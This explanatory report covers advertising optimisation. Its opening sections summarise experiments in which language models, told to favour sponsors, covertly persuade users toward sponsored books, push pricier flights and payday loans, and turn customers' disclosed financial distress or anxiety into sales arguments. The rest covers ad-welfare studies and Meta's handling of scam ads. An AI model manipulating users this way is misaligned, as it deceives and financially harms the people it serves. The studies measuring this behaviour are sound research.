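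Other companies have made different choices about where, or whether, to show ads. Qiu and Mei report that Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answer, with a sentence explaining their connection to the conversation, and that Google in some markets also shows ads within its AI-written search summaries. Anthropic has said that its chatbot Claude will stay free of ads. Qiu and Mei found no disclosed auction for putting sponsored content into the generated text itself in any of the large systems they examined.

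Companies can work ads into a chatbot's replies with little technical difficulty. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a model to do this lowered its scores by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. A company that measured only the quality of its chatbot's answers would hardly notice the drop.

### How far a persuasive chatbot can move a choice

In the experiments that follow, researchers studied models that had been told to favour sponsors in their answers. The results therefore measure how much influence a company could have if it wanted to. They can't show that a system optimised for revenue would learn the same behaviour without being told.

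*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the largest test with real people. The 2,012 participants, all frequent e-book readers, each chose a Kindle book to receive after the study. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books towards the top. The rest talked to one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

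In one group, the chatbot placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. In the others, it had instructions to persuade people to choose them, more openly in some groups than in others. Afterwards, participants named any books they thought the system had promoted. The detection score below is the share of those books that were actually sponsored, or zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

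| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would lead people to pick a sponsored option about 20% of the time. Position alone had little effect, but persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate of sponsored choices compared with search. Only 22.3% of the people whom the chatbot tried to persuade reported any bias, and that fell to 14.6% when it also hid the attempt. Hiding the attempt made the chatbot less persuasive, so a company would face a trade-off between influence and secrecy. The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a difference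 that could be due to chance.

To test whether people valued the book they had chosen, the researchers offered them $1 in place of it. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had created real interest rather than just pressuring people into agreeing. They may be right, but with about 400 people in each group, the comparison would often miss a drop of five percentage points in the share who kept the book.

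The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. In each group that had faced persuasion, the share who kept a sponsored book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept one at first. The share in the search group fell by 1.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Most people stood by their choice, and some of those who gave up the book may have been reacting more to being tricked than to the book itself.

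The design also limited the harm. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so they were on average as good as the others, and nobody paid for one. In a real market, the seller who gains most from a persuasive chatbot may be one whose product wouldn't sell on its merits. The experiment shows that a chatbot can redirect choices among similar products, but not how people would feel about a worse or more expensive one.

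### A sponsored flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied cases where favouring a sponsor costs the customer money. In a test with no human customers, they set up 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site and suggested, without ordering them to, that they favour certain airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

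Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. On average, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Models recommended it more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%), which is consistent with giving some weight to what people can afford.

When a customer asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, GPT-5.1 still brought up a sponsored flight 88% of the time. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight in any model's replies, so a rule against false claims would not have caught this behaviour. The models influenced the choice by what they mentioned, how warmly they described it and whether they disclosed the sponsorship.

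*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study with ten open models and two older OpenAI ones. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. The figure for the open models ranged from 47% to 71% depending on which language model graded the same replies.

The replication also tested what customers could do for themselves, by adding one short request to the customer's message:

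| Request added by the customer | Open models | OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The paper's title credits the table, but that request also tells the model to choose by price, and this instruction works almost as well without a table. Choosing by price is an excellent defence for flights. It would help less with a mattress or a sleep supplement, where the cheapest product may not be the best and the chatbot would still have to judge quality. The customer also has to suspect a problem, and most of Salvi and colleagues' participants didn't.

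Maier and colleagues found no such defence for people in financial distress. They told models to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans, and then had a customer describe money problems. The open models named such a lender or loan in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. The keyword search used to count these replies would also include warnings against such loans, but a check of 30 replies suggested that warnings were rare.

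### Using what the customer reveals

When someone explains a problem to a chatbot, the chatbot could use those details to sell them something. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would do this. They collected 540 everyday decisions with two options, found which option each model normally recommended, and then instructed it to promote the other. In one example, an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without an instruction to promote either option, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take it.

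Fourteen of the 15 models followed the hidden goal. Across the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed the company's preferred option rose from 14% to 54%. To see whether vulnerability mattered, the researchers compared messages that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." The hidden goal made the models use the customer's situation as a sales argument more often, and this increase was 10.4 points larger when money was tight and 6.7 points larger when the customer was anxious. Customers who admitted knowing little about the subject were slightly less exposed than those who claimed some knowledge.

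The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, one of the newest models, which pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies no matter how the researchers worded the instruction. Models can evidently learn to refuse this kind of instruction, so results from 2025 models may not apply to later ones.

### Being told and being rewarded

Some evidence suggests that the models in these experiments were following instructions and not pursuing profit. When Maier and colleagues raised the booking site's commission from 1% to 20% of the fare, one model's rate of sponsored recommendations changed by at most 7 points. When they raised the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000, it changed by about 80 points. A system trained to maximise commission would presumably have responded strongly to the higher commission.

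Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested the effects of an incentive and an instruction separately. One model asked a simulated shopper a question, and a second model, which was not told about the sponsor, used the answer to recommend one of two products. Telling the first model that the platform would benefit from selling one product, but that it should remain helpful, changed none of 40 recommendations. Telling it to ask about the sponsored product's strong point and not the rival's raised the share of recommendations for the sponsored product from 40% to 70%. The set-up was small and artificial, but it suggests that telling a model about an incentive may not be enough to make it favour the sponsor.

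Training is different because it rewards whatever works, even if nobody has described it. Williams and colleagues' model learned to find gullible users without being told to. But they rewarded it for approval, not sales, and the evidence from training models to sell is weaker and more mixed. *Moloch's Bargain* found a small rise in misrepresentation, while the chatbot in Tannenbaum's trial was accurate.

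A promise that ads don't influence answers therefore has to cover how a company trains and chooses its models, as well as the instructions it gives them. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot, neither with any instructions about sponsors, and keeps the one that earns more from the ads below its answers. If one version tends to turn a question about poor sleep into a conversation about products, more of its users will see and click ads for supplements. The company would then keep that version, even though no advertiser had paid to influence its answers.

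## Whether optimised advertising leaves consumers worse off

The same ad auction finds buyers for both miracle pills and specialist insoles, so knowing how optimisation works isn't enough to tell whether it leaves consumers worse off overall. Researchers have mostly studied whether online ads work for advertisers, and fewer have tried to measure how the ads affect consumers.

### What would count as harm

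Five kinds of evidence bear on the question, and each leaves something out:

- **Prices.** Someone who pays $50 for a lamp that another shop sells for $40 has lost $10, unless the other shop is unreliable or takes an hour to find.
- **Quality.** A useless product is a loss at any price, but buyers often can't judge quality. Star ratings partly reflect expectations, so a cheap laptop can get more stars than a much better one.
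- **Regret.** Asking people whether they wish they hadn't bought something captures losses that prices miss, but not the losses of people who never noticed that an ad misled them.
- **Willingness to pay to avoid ads.** This puts a dollar value on annoyance, minus whatever use people think they get from ads. It can't include costs that they don't connect with the ads.
- **Losses to fraud.** These are the clearest harm, but the totals depend on victims realising what happened and reporting it. They also don't show how much people would have lost if platforms had shown the same ads at random.

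Whether optimised advertising leaves consumers worse off depends on what it is compared with, however that is measured. Researchers can compare a targeted ad with no ad, an untargeted ad, or what the person would have found by searching. Most experiments so far compare ads with no ads, which tests advertising as a whole and optimisation only indirectly.

Some harms may not show up in any of the five measures. The economist Alessandro Acquisti, who worked on several of these studies, told the FTC that standard economic tools are poorly suited to privacy harms, which are diffuse, slow to appear and rarely felt consciously, according to MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The FTC, Consumer Data Collection and the Future of Online Advertising*.

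### Targeted ads compared with a search

Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022), in *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, compared the products in people's ads with what a quick search would have found. They asked 487 Americans to visit websites on their own computers and copy the links from three ads each, which produced 1,169 usable ads for physical products. For each ad, assistants searched Google for a similar product and took a result from the first page. The researchers also added a random product that had been advertised to a different participant.

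The search results were on average 10% cheaper than the ads, but they were often for different products. For 609 of the ads, other shops sold the same item. The ad's price for these items was 7.75% below the average of the other sellers on the first page of results, and 7.9% above the cheapest. So the ad saved money for someone who would otherwise have picked one of those sellers at random, but was slightly more expensive for someone who would have looked for the lowest price.

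The sellers in the ads had worse records than those in the search results. Many more of them had an F, or no grade at all, from the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that grades companies partly on how they handle complaints. Their average customer rating was slightly lower, at 3.41 out of 5 compared with 3.53. They also tended to be smaller and less familiar. The 20 most common sites supplied half of the search results but only 35% of the ads, so the ads did introduce people to shops that a search would rarely have shown them.

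Participants later rated the products on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The researchers' later slides, *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (2024), give these averages:

| Rating | Targeted ad | Search result | Random product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.01 | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Fairness of price | 4.45 | 4.66 | 4.29 |
| Quality | 4.81 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| Intention to buy | 3.16 | 3.05 | 2.79 |

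People found the targeted products more relevant than random ones, but not clearly more relevant than the search results. A second study, with 490 people in 2022, found the same patterns, but the advantage over random products disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether people had recently searched for the product. Much of the targeting may have shown people products they were already looking for.

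In the second study, participants said whether they would buy each product both before and after learning the seller's ratings. The researchers used the answers to estimate how much people would gain from each kind of offer. Targeted ads ranked highest until people saw the ratings, when search results overtook them. Part of the ads' appeal therefore seems to have depended on people not knowing the sellers' ratings.

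The researchers cite an economic model as a possible explanation. In the model, some sellers compete on price for people who shop around, while others charge more and sell to people who don't. If that is right, these ads mainly harm people who buy directly from the ads. But nobody in either study bought anything, and the results cover display ads on desktop computers, which may differ from ads on phones or social media.

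### Facebook users who never saw ads in their feed

Since 2013, Facebook has kept the newsfeeds of a random 0.5% of its users free of ads for as long as they have their accounts. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used this experiment to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to people.

In spring 2022, researchers surveyed 53,083 Facebook users in 13 countries, some who saw ads and some who didn't. They offered each person a random amount between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month. They later carried out the offer for a few randomly chosen people who had accepted, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly. The researchers used the share who refused at each price to estimate the amount at which half of each group would agree to leave. It was $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them.

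A gap of 90 cents could easily arise by chance (p = 0.43). The 95% confidence interval runs from ads lowering Facebook's value by $3.06 a month to ads raising it by $1.25. This is strong evidence against the claim that ads seriously harm the typical user's experience. If annoyance at ads lowered Facebook's value to that user by even $5 a month, a study of this size would almost certainly have detected it. The estimate is less precise relative to what the ads earn. Facebook's revenue at the time was $3.18 per user per month worldwide, and $16.10 in the United States and Canada.

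People with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without them, but did not value the service detectably less. This is another reason to doubt that time spent on a service measures what people get from it.

The survey measured how much people value Facebook, not how well their purchases turn out. Someone who buys a useless supplement through an ad may value Facebook as much as before, because her friends are still there. In slides also titled *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, the researchers acknowledge that a full analysis should also look at people who click an ad and buy something.

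The experiment could also have missed some benefits of ads. Removing ads for one person doesn't change shops or their prices, but removing them for everyone might. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that when digital ads in the United States became less effective, markets became more concentrated and prices rose. Four of the seven researchers worked for Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the research. The team publicly registered the survey but not the original experiment.

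### How a typical effect near zero can hide large losses

Suppose that each month, ads help 980 out of 1,000 people find useful products, worth $1 to each of them, and lead the other 20 to lose $49 each. The gains and losses each total $980, so the average effect is zero, although 20 people are much worse off.

The Facebook study compared medians, which are even less sensitive to losses of this kind. In the example, the median person gains $1. Even if ads made 2% of users stop valuing Facebook altogether, the median would fall only to about the old 49th percentile, which is probably too small a change for the study to detect.

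The researchers divided their sample by region, how long people had been on Facebook and how much time they spent there, and found no significant effect of ads in any group. They did not report results by age, income or money problems. Those divisions matter more here because some people see far more deceptive ads than others.

None of this is evidence that the hidden losses exist. A median near zero would also be consistent with ads making little difference to most people and greatly benefiting a few, such as those who found the insole.

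### Experiments with ad blockers

Ad blockers let researchers remove ads from more than one site at a time. *The Impact of Ad-Blockers on Product Search and Purchase Behavior* (Frik, Haviland and Acquisti, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which 212 people shopped online, half of them with ads blocked. Participants had up to $25 towards a product and kept any change, so a bad choice could cost them money (*Ads may not provide benefits companies say they do*, 2020). The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups in the prices they paid, the effort they spent searching or their satisfaction. The experiment did not test personal targeting, because the ads matched the search or the page and participants used the laboratory's computers.

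Lin, Cheyre and Acquisti (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Ad-Blocking*, ran a four-week field experiment in which they paid some ad-blocker users to uninstall their blockers and some non-users to install one. Including the control groups, 370 people completed the experiment. Those who installed a blocker regretted their recent purchases less, by about a third of a standard deviation. Those who removed one were less satisfied with their purchases by a similar amount, but this result was only marginally significant. Neither group's spending changed detectably.

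These are among the most direct results on regret, but they come from a preliminary draft and are fragile. Apart from the change in how many ads people saw, the researchers made about two dozen comparisons and found three significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. People also knew whether they had installed a blocker, which could have affected their answers. And only 71% of the people asked to install one finished, compared with 92% of their control group, so those who stayed may have been the ones who liked it.

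In the same study, about half of people would switch in either direction for $20 or less, while some wanted more than $100 to give up their ad blocker and others wanted more than $100 to install one. The second group may value ads, or may not want unfamiliar software on their computers. The experiment left out everyone who asked for more than $20.30, so it can't show how ads affect the people who feel most strongly about them.

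A much larger study followed people who chose to install an ad blocker. According to ARF, an advertising research organisation, Vilma Todri analysed the online visits and purchases of more than 90,000 American buyers from 2015 to 2018. People spent less after installing a blocker, especially on brands that were new to them. This may have left them worse off if they missed good products, or better off if they avoided things they didn't need.

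### What small advertisers gain

The best evidence of a benefit concerns advertisers. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2025) measured what businesses on Meta would lose if they could no longer optimise for purchases on their own sites. This optimisation needs offsite data, which the tracking pixel reports to Meta.

The researchers took live campaigns by more than 70,000 advertisers and switched a small part of the traffic to optimising for link clicks, which Meta can record without that data. They ran lift tests on both types of optimisation, so the results count only customers gained because of the ads. With purchase optimisation, the median cost of an extra customer was $38.16. The median loss of effectiveness would raise that cost by 31%, to $49.93. At those costs, $1,000 would bring in about 20 new customers instead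 of 26.

Wernerfelt and colleagues found that small advertisers would lose the most. This fits the finding that display ads gave smaller shops more of a chance than search results did. Two of the four researchers worked at Meta during the research, and Meta could review the paper for confidential information but had no right to block it over its findings.

A lower cost per customer helps consumers only if the extra customers are glad they bought. Ads that used offsite data also produced more long-term customers per dollar, which is some evidence that they are. Becker Friedman Institute's *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*, which summarises an earlier draft, explains that the researchers checked purchases six months later. People who come back to a shop are probably not unhappy with it, though forgotten subscriptions can also show up as repeat purchases.

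Rules that limit tracking could help some consumers but hurt small businesses. Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, review the economic research and conclude that the benefits and costs of targeted advertising are unevenly distributed. They also see growing evidence that limiting tracking can benefit consumers.

### Who bears the losses

The harms researchers have measured are modest. People who buy from a display ad tend to pay somewhat more than the lowest price available and to deal with somewhat worse sellers. People without ad blockers may regret more of what they buy. The higher prices affect people who don't compare prices, who may be short of time or not mind paying $3 more.

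Large losses among a vulnerable minority remain an inference, drawn mainly from the concentration of deceptive ads among certain users and from the way ad delivery systems target likely responders. None of these welfare studies followed the same people from the prediction that they would respond to an ad through to the purchase and the loss.

Newer experiments may narrow the gap. Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo registered *Advertising and the Cost of Search* in August 2026 and have not yet reported results. They plan to have 1,200 Americans browse for three months with no display ads, with ads based only on the page they are reading, or with ordinary personalised ads. Comparing the last two groups should separate the effect of personal targeting from that of advertising in general. Another registered trial, *Experience and the Demand for Ad Personalization*, changes people's personalisation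 settings on Google, Meta and Amazon.

Acquisti and his co-authors will record returns, cancellations, satisfaction and the effort of shopping, and plan to compare people by age, income, education and computer skills. They rightly describe these comparisons as exploratory. With 400 people in each group, the trial can reliably detect an average difference of about 0.2 standard deviations in outcomes measured once per person. Among the poorest quarter, the difference would have to be twice as large to be detected reliably. If 2% of people lose heavily, each group would contain about eight of them.

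## Changing the objective: quality scores, penalties and fraud thresholds

A platform can make harm count against an ad by lowering the ad's score, banning it before the auction, or limiting what the delivery software may do. Each method needs a measurable sign of harm. These signs are proxy metrics too, so an advertiser or a platform may improve them without reducing the harm.

### Hides and reports

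A platform can use records of people hiding or reporting ads to predict how others will react to an ad, and lower that ad's quality term accordingly. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Meta's software sets this term and that advertisers can't see it.

In the earlier auction between a shoe ad and a miracle supplement, the supplement lost only if its penalty was more than 14 cents per impression. If one person in a thousand hides the supplement ad, the platform would have to charge $140 per hide. At that rate, a shoe ad worth 2 cents per impression would lose all its value if one person in 7,000 hid it. A charge large enough to stop a profitable scam would therefore also stop many harmless ads.

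The people who hide a misleading ad are also probably not the ones it deceives. Someone who believes an ad for a miracle cure may buy the product instead of hiding the ad. If the software predicts hides separately for each person, the penalty will be smallest when the ad is shown to the people most likely to believe it. A platform could avoid this by first showing each new ad to a random sample and applying the sample's hide rate to everyone. Sellers could still open a new account once the hides accumulate, or report their competitors' ads.

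### Signals from after the purchase

Refunds, complaints and survey answers come from buyers, so they are better evidence of whether an ad misled anyone. Suppose the platform asks a random sample of buyers what they thought they were paying for, and subtracts $60 from the ad's value for each purchase it expects to involve a misunderstanding. If 60% of supplement buyers misunderstood the terms, the penalty is 0.4% × 60% × $60, or 14.4 cents per impression. The ad's value falls from 16 cents to 1.6 cents, and the shoe ad wins.

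The specialist insole had the same bid and predicted action rate as the supplement. If only 5% of the insole's buyers misunderstood the offer, its penalty is 1.2 cents and it still wins easily. The penalty therefore gives different scores to two ads that previously scored the same.

Sellers can lower their refund rate by making refunds hard to get. They have less control over survey results if the platform chooses which buyers to ask. But buyers who still believe a false claim won't report it in a survey, so for health products the platform would also need evidence about the product itself.

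### How Google measured ad blindness

Another option is to judge ads by their effect on people's later behaviour. Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) did this in *Focusing on the Long-term*, which studied ad blindness, or people's learned habit of ignoring ads.

An ordinary A/B test can miss this habit because it takes time to form. Suppose a search engine shows 20% more ads, and clicks rise by 20%. If people then become 20% less likely to click on any given ad, total clicks end up 4% lower than before the change.

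To measure the learning, the researchers showed two randomly chosen groups different ads for a while, then showed both the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the groups had seen earlier. To follow the learning as it happened, they also compared people who stayed in an experiment throughout with people whom the software reassigned at random each day.

The quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked affected how willing they were to click on ads later. Quality was judged by an ad's relevance and the page it led to. Google can measure both immediately, so the researchers could build a model that used them to predict the slower change in people's willingness to click. Google then gave ad quality more weight in its search auction and halved the number of ads on mobile search.

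In this case, maximising long-term revenue favoured fewer, better ads, because people who realise that an ad wasted their time may ignore the next one. It would not protect people who never discover that an ad fooled them, since they have no reason to stop clicking. A system with this objective can also gain by making people more responsive to ads, as the video app in the earlier example did.

People may also keep using a service they distrust. According to an internal memo described in *Low-quality content never dented Meta's ad numbers, Horwitz tells BBC* (Rijo, 2026), Meta's users distrusted the company but kept logging in.

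### Rules outside the score

A high enough bid can overcome a penalty, but not a ban. Google's *Expanding our Misrepresentation policy to better address clickbait advertising* (2020) announced a rule against ads that use tragedies, scandals or shame to pressure people into clicking immediately, when the claim is false or not urgent. One of its examples is "He won't stop - shamed in rehab! Click here now!" Such an ad might have a high click-through rate, but the rule should keep it out of the auction.

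Google said it took down more than 51 million sensationalist ads in 2019 under several older policies. That figure doesn't show how many it missed. The remaining ads still compete for clicks, so testing will tend to find wording just within the rules.

Internal Meta documents obtained by the news agency Reuters show how many scams a rule can miss. The Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the agency's articles from November and December 2025. In late 2024, police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the company's policies, and that the others violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". These included offers of 80% off a designer brand and ads for fake concert tickets.

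### A limit on demographic skew

A platform can also keep its objective but restrict the results. The best-documented case concerns discrimination, not deception. In 2022 Meta settled US government allegations about housing ads and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which limits how far the audience that sees a housing ad can differ from the audience eligible to see it.

For each group, the system calculates an expected share, which is the group's share of all the ads that Meta recently showed to the eligible audience. It compares this with the group's actual share of the housing ad's impressions:

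Variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |expected share − actual share|

If men and women should each get 50% of impressions but men get 40% and women 60%, the variance is 10%. This is not the usual statistical meaning of "variance". While the ad runs, the software raises or lowers its bids for particular people to reduce the gap. Variance by race has to be below 10% for 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions.

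Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running the same ads with and without it. They used ads for golf, a hair product, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and labelled one copy of each as a housing ad to turn the system on. They ran 36 pairs, with a $20 budget for each ad. Half of the tests measured race and the other half gender.

Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without the system and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 below 5%. Gender was already fairly balanced. But ads with the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost 12.02% more.

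The researchers couldn't see Meta's expected shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on. This method probably makes those ads look closer to the target than they were, but it can't explain why ads for golf and for a hair product reached audiences with such similar racial mixes. The two copies of each ad also went to different sets of people, so competition from other advertisers may account for some of the difference in cost.

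Meta could satisfy the settlement without giving more people access to housing ads, in three ways:

- The settlement counts impressions, not people. Showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced.
- Large and small ads count equally. In a sample of political ads, exempting the largest 19% would exempt about 79% of impressions.
- The system can balance an audience by showing the ad to fewer people in the favoured group. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups saw it less.

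Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but the hair-product ad's audience changed less under those labels. It was 60% to 65% Black with no label, 55% to 60% with a job or credit label, and 43% to 44% with a housing label. The legal target for housing ads seems to explain the difference.

When the researchers used a simpler method, splitting an ad's budget into separate campaigns for each group, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at lower cost. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, used a similar split for a US state agency whose Google ads for business owners had gone disproportionately to men. Their split, which included people whose gender Google couldn't infer, reduced the skew and cost less than targeting only by known gender, though ignoring gender altogether would have been cheaper still.

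A platform could limit exposure to suspicious ads in the same way, for instance by showing each person at most one a day from advertisers it suspects of fraud. It could measure the cost with the same kind of paired test. Unlike a limit based on age or race, this one would not require the platform to decide who is vulnerable.

### Meta's estimates of scam advertising

The Reuters documents describe how Meta weighed such measures. In late 2024, the company projected that 10.1% of its revenue that year, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. This category includes illegal gambling, sexual services and dubious health products as well as fraud. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and told Reuters that it included many legitimate ads, but he didn't give a corrected figure. According to Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*,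 Meta would say only that fraud made up less than 10% of revenue.

According to a document from December 2024, Meta showed an estimated 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Another put the revenue from these ads at about $7 billion a year. The figures imply that Meta earned about $1.28 per thousand showings. If such an ad took $500 from one person in every 100,000 who saw it, the public would lose $5 per thousand showings, about four times what Meta earned.

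The documents also say that people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's software tries to match ads to their interests. Outside audits could only infer this mechanism, but these documents come from the company that has the delivery data. Reuters doesn't report how many more scam ads these people see. Meta replied generally that the documents "present a selective view" of its work against fraud, and Reuters reports no more specific answer about this ad matching or the certainty Meta required for a ban.

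Jeff Horwitz, the main reporter, also tested the ad system by buying ads that promised a 10% return every week. A Meta tool suggested ten AI-made variants, including one that began "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Meta's system offered to test them all and spend the money on whichever performed best. No one at Meta had to write the variants or choose who would see them. Horwitz turned down the offer, but a fraudster would have had little reason to decline it.

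### Banning only at 95% certainty

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. A simple model shows what this threshold implies. Let p be the probability of fraud, W the cost of banning an honest advertiser and F the cost of leaving a fraudster in place. Banning has an average cost of (1 − p)W, and not banning has an average cost of pF. Banning is therefore cheaper when:

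p > W / (W + F)

If a 95% threshold minimises total loss, W/F must be 0.95/0.05, so a wrongful ban counts as much as 19 missed frauds. Suppose 100 advertisers each have a 90% chance of being fraudulent. Banning them all would stop about 90 frauds but also remove about 10 honest businesses. Those 10 wrongful bans count as much as 190 missed frauds, which outweighs the 90 frauds stopped, so all 100 advertisers stay.

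Meta may not have chosen the threshold this way, and the calculation assumes that the probabilities from Meta's software are accurate. Meta also had the milder option of charging suspected fraudsters more. The ratio is then between the extra damage a ban does to an honest advertiser and the harm a fraudster can still do while paying the higher price.

Even so, a ratio of 19 seems much too high from the public's point of view. If a wrongful ban costs a business $1,000 and a fraudster would take $5,000 from victims, the best threshold for a ban is a fraud probability of about 17%. Meta's own costs are different, because it loses a customer when it wrongly bans a business but earns revenue from the fraud it misses. Fraud costs Meta money mainly through fines, lost trust and legitimate advertisers who leave.

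When the software wrongly suspects an honest advertiser, an identity check does less damage than a ban. According to Meta's documents, checks cost $20 or more per advertiser, and in the company's tests they cut scam ads by as much as 29%. If a $20 check prevented 29% of the $5,000 loss, it would be worth doing whenever the chance of fraud was above about 1.4%.

Meta was also more tolerant of larger advertisers. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some big spenders received more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts.

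### How penalty bids work

In 2024 Meta began making suspected fraudsters pay more to win ad auctions if they fell short of the threshold for a ban. It called these charges penalty bids.

In this invented example, a scam ad is worth 16 cents per impression to its seller. The best competing ad is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 20 cents, and the winner pays just enough to win. With an 8-cent penalty, the scam ad wins only if the competing ad is worth less than 8 cents, and the seller then pays the competing ad's value plus 8 cents.

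| Penalty | Auctions the scam ad wins out of 1,000 | Average price paid | Platform's income from the scam ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 8 cents | $64 |
| 4 cents | 600 | 10 cents | $60 |
| 8 cents | 400 | 12 cents | $48 |
| 12 cents | 200 | 14 cents | $28 |

A 4-cent penalty removes a quarter of the scam ad's impressions but only 6% of the platform's income from it. The platform also earns money from the ads that replace it. The documents likewise state that Meta would sell fewer scam ads but make more from each, offsetting some of the lost revenue. Stone told Reuters that the aim was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests after the launch showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower total revenue.

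The policy therefore seems to have reduced scams at some cost to Meta, which counts in its favour. But a penalty removes the advertisers who can least afford it, and these may not be the most harmful ones. With an 8-cent penalty, a fraud worth 50 cents per impression would win every auction, while an honest business that the software wrongly suspects would never win with an ad worth 5 cents.

Penalty income also gives the platform a reason to stop investigating a suspect at 94% certainty. The platform could remove this incentive by paying the extra income into a fund for victims.

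Meta used the penalty even when it had good evidence that an advertiser was breaking its rules. It found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices, but it charged the company more instead of removing it. Meta says it later cut ties with the company.

### The revenue guardrail and the targets

In the first half of 2025, according to a February document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue. That figure, about $135 million out of $90 billion, included losses from legitimate ads that the team blocked by mistake. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

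The housing system limits how skewed an audience can be, and Meta adjusts its bids to meet that limit. The guardrail instead limited how much revenue Meta could lose by enforcing its rules, so the team would have had to stop enforcing them at that limit even if most of the fraud was still running.

After a meeting with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives set targets for the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods:

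| Date | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 2024 (estimate) | 10.1% |
| End of 2025 | 7.3% |
| End of 2026 | 6.0% |
| 2027 | 5.8% |

Even at the last target, the share would have been worth about $9.5 billion a year, based on Meta's 2024 revenue. To cut the share by 2.8 percentage points in 2025 while losing only 0.15% of revenue, Meta would have had to replace about 95% of the lost income with income from other ads. That may be possible, because another advertiser usually wins the space when Meta removes an ad.

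The documents also compared this revenue with possible fines. Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion, but earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the greatest legal risk. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

### Scams that move to another country

Taiwan required platforms to verify every advertiser and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Taiwan's government says investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%, though it also introduced its own detection software and a reporting website.

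But many of the blocked advertisers had chosen several countries, so Meta's delivery software spent their budgets on showing the ads more often in the others. One document recorded that revenue had moved to the remaining countries, with the comment "This would go for harm as well." The software was still maximising results for the advertiser, and the rule had only reduced the number of countries where it could do so.

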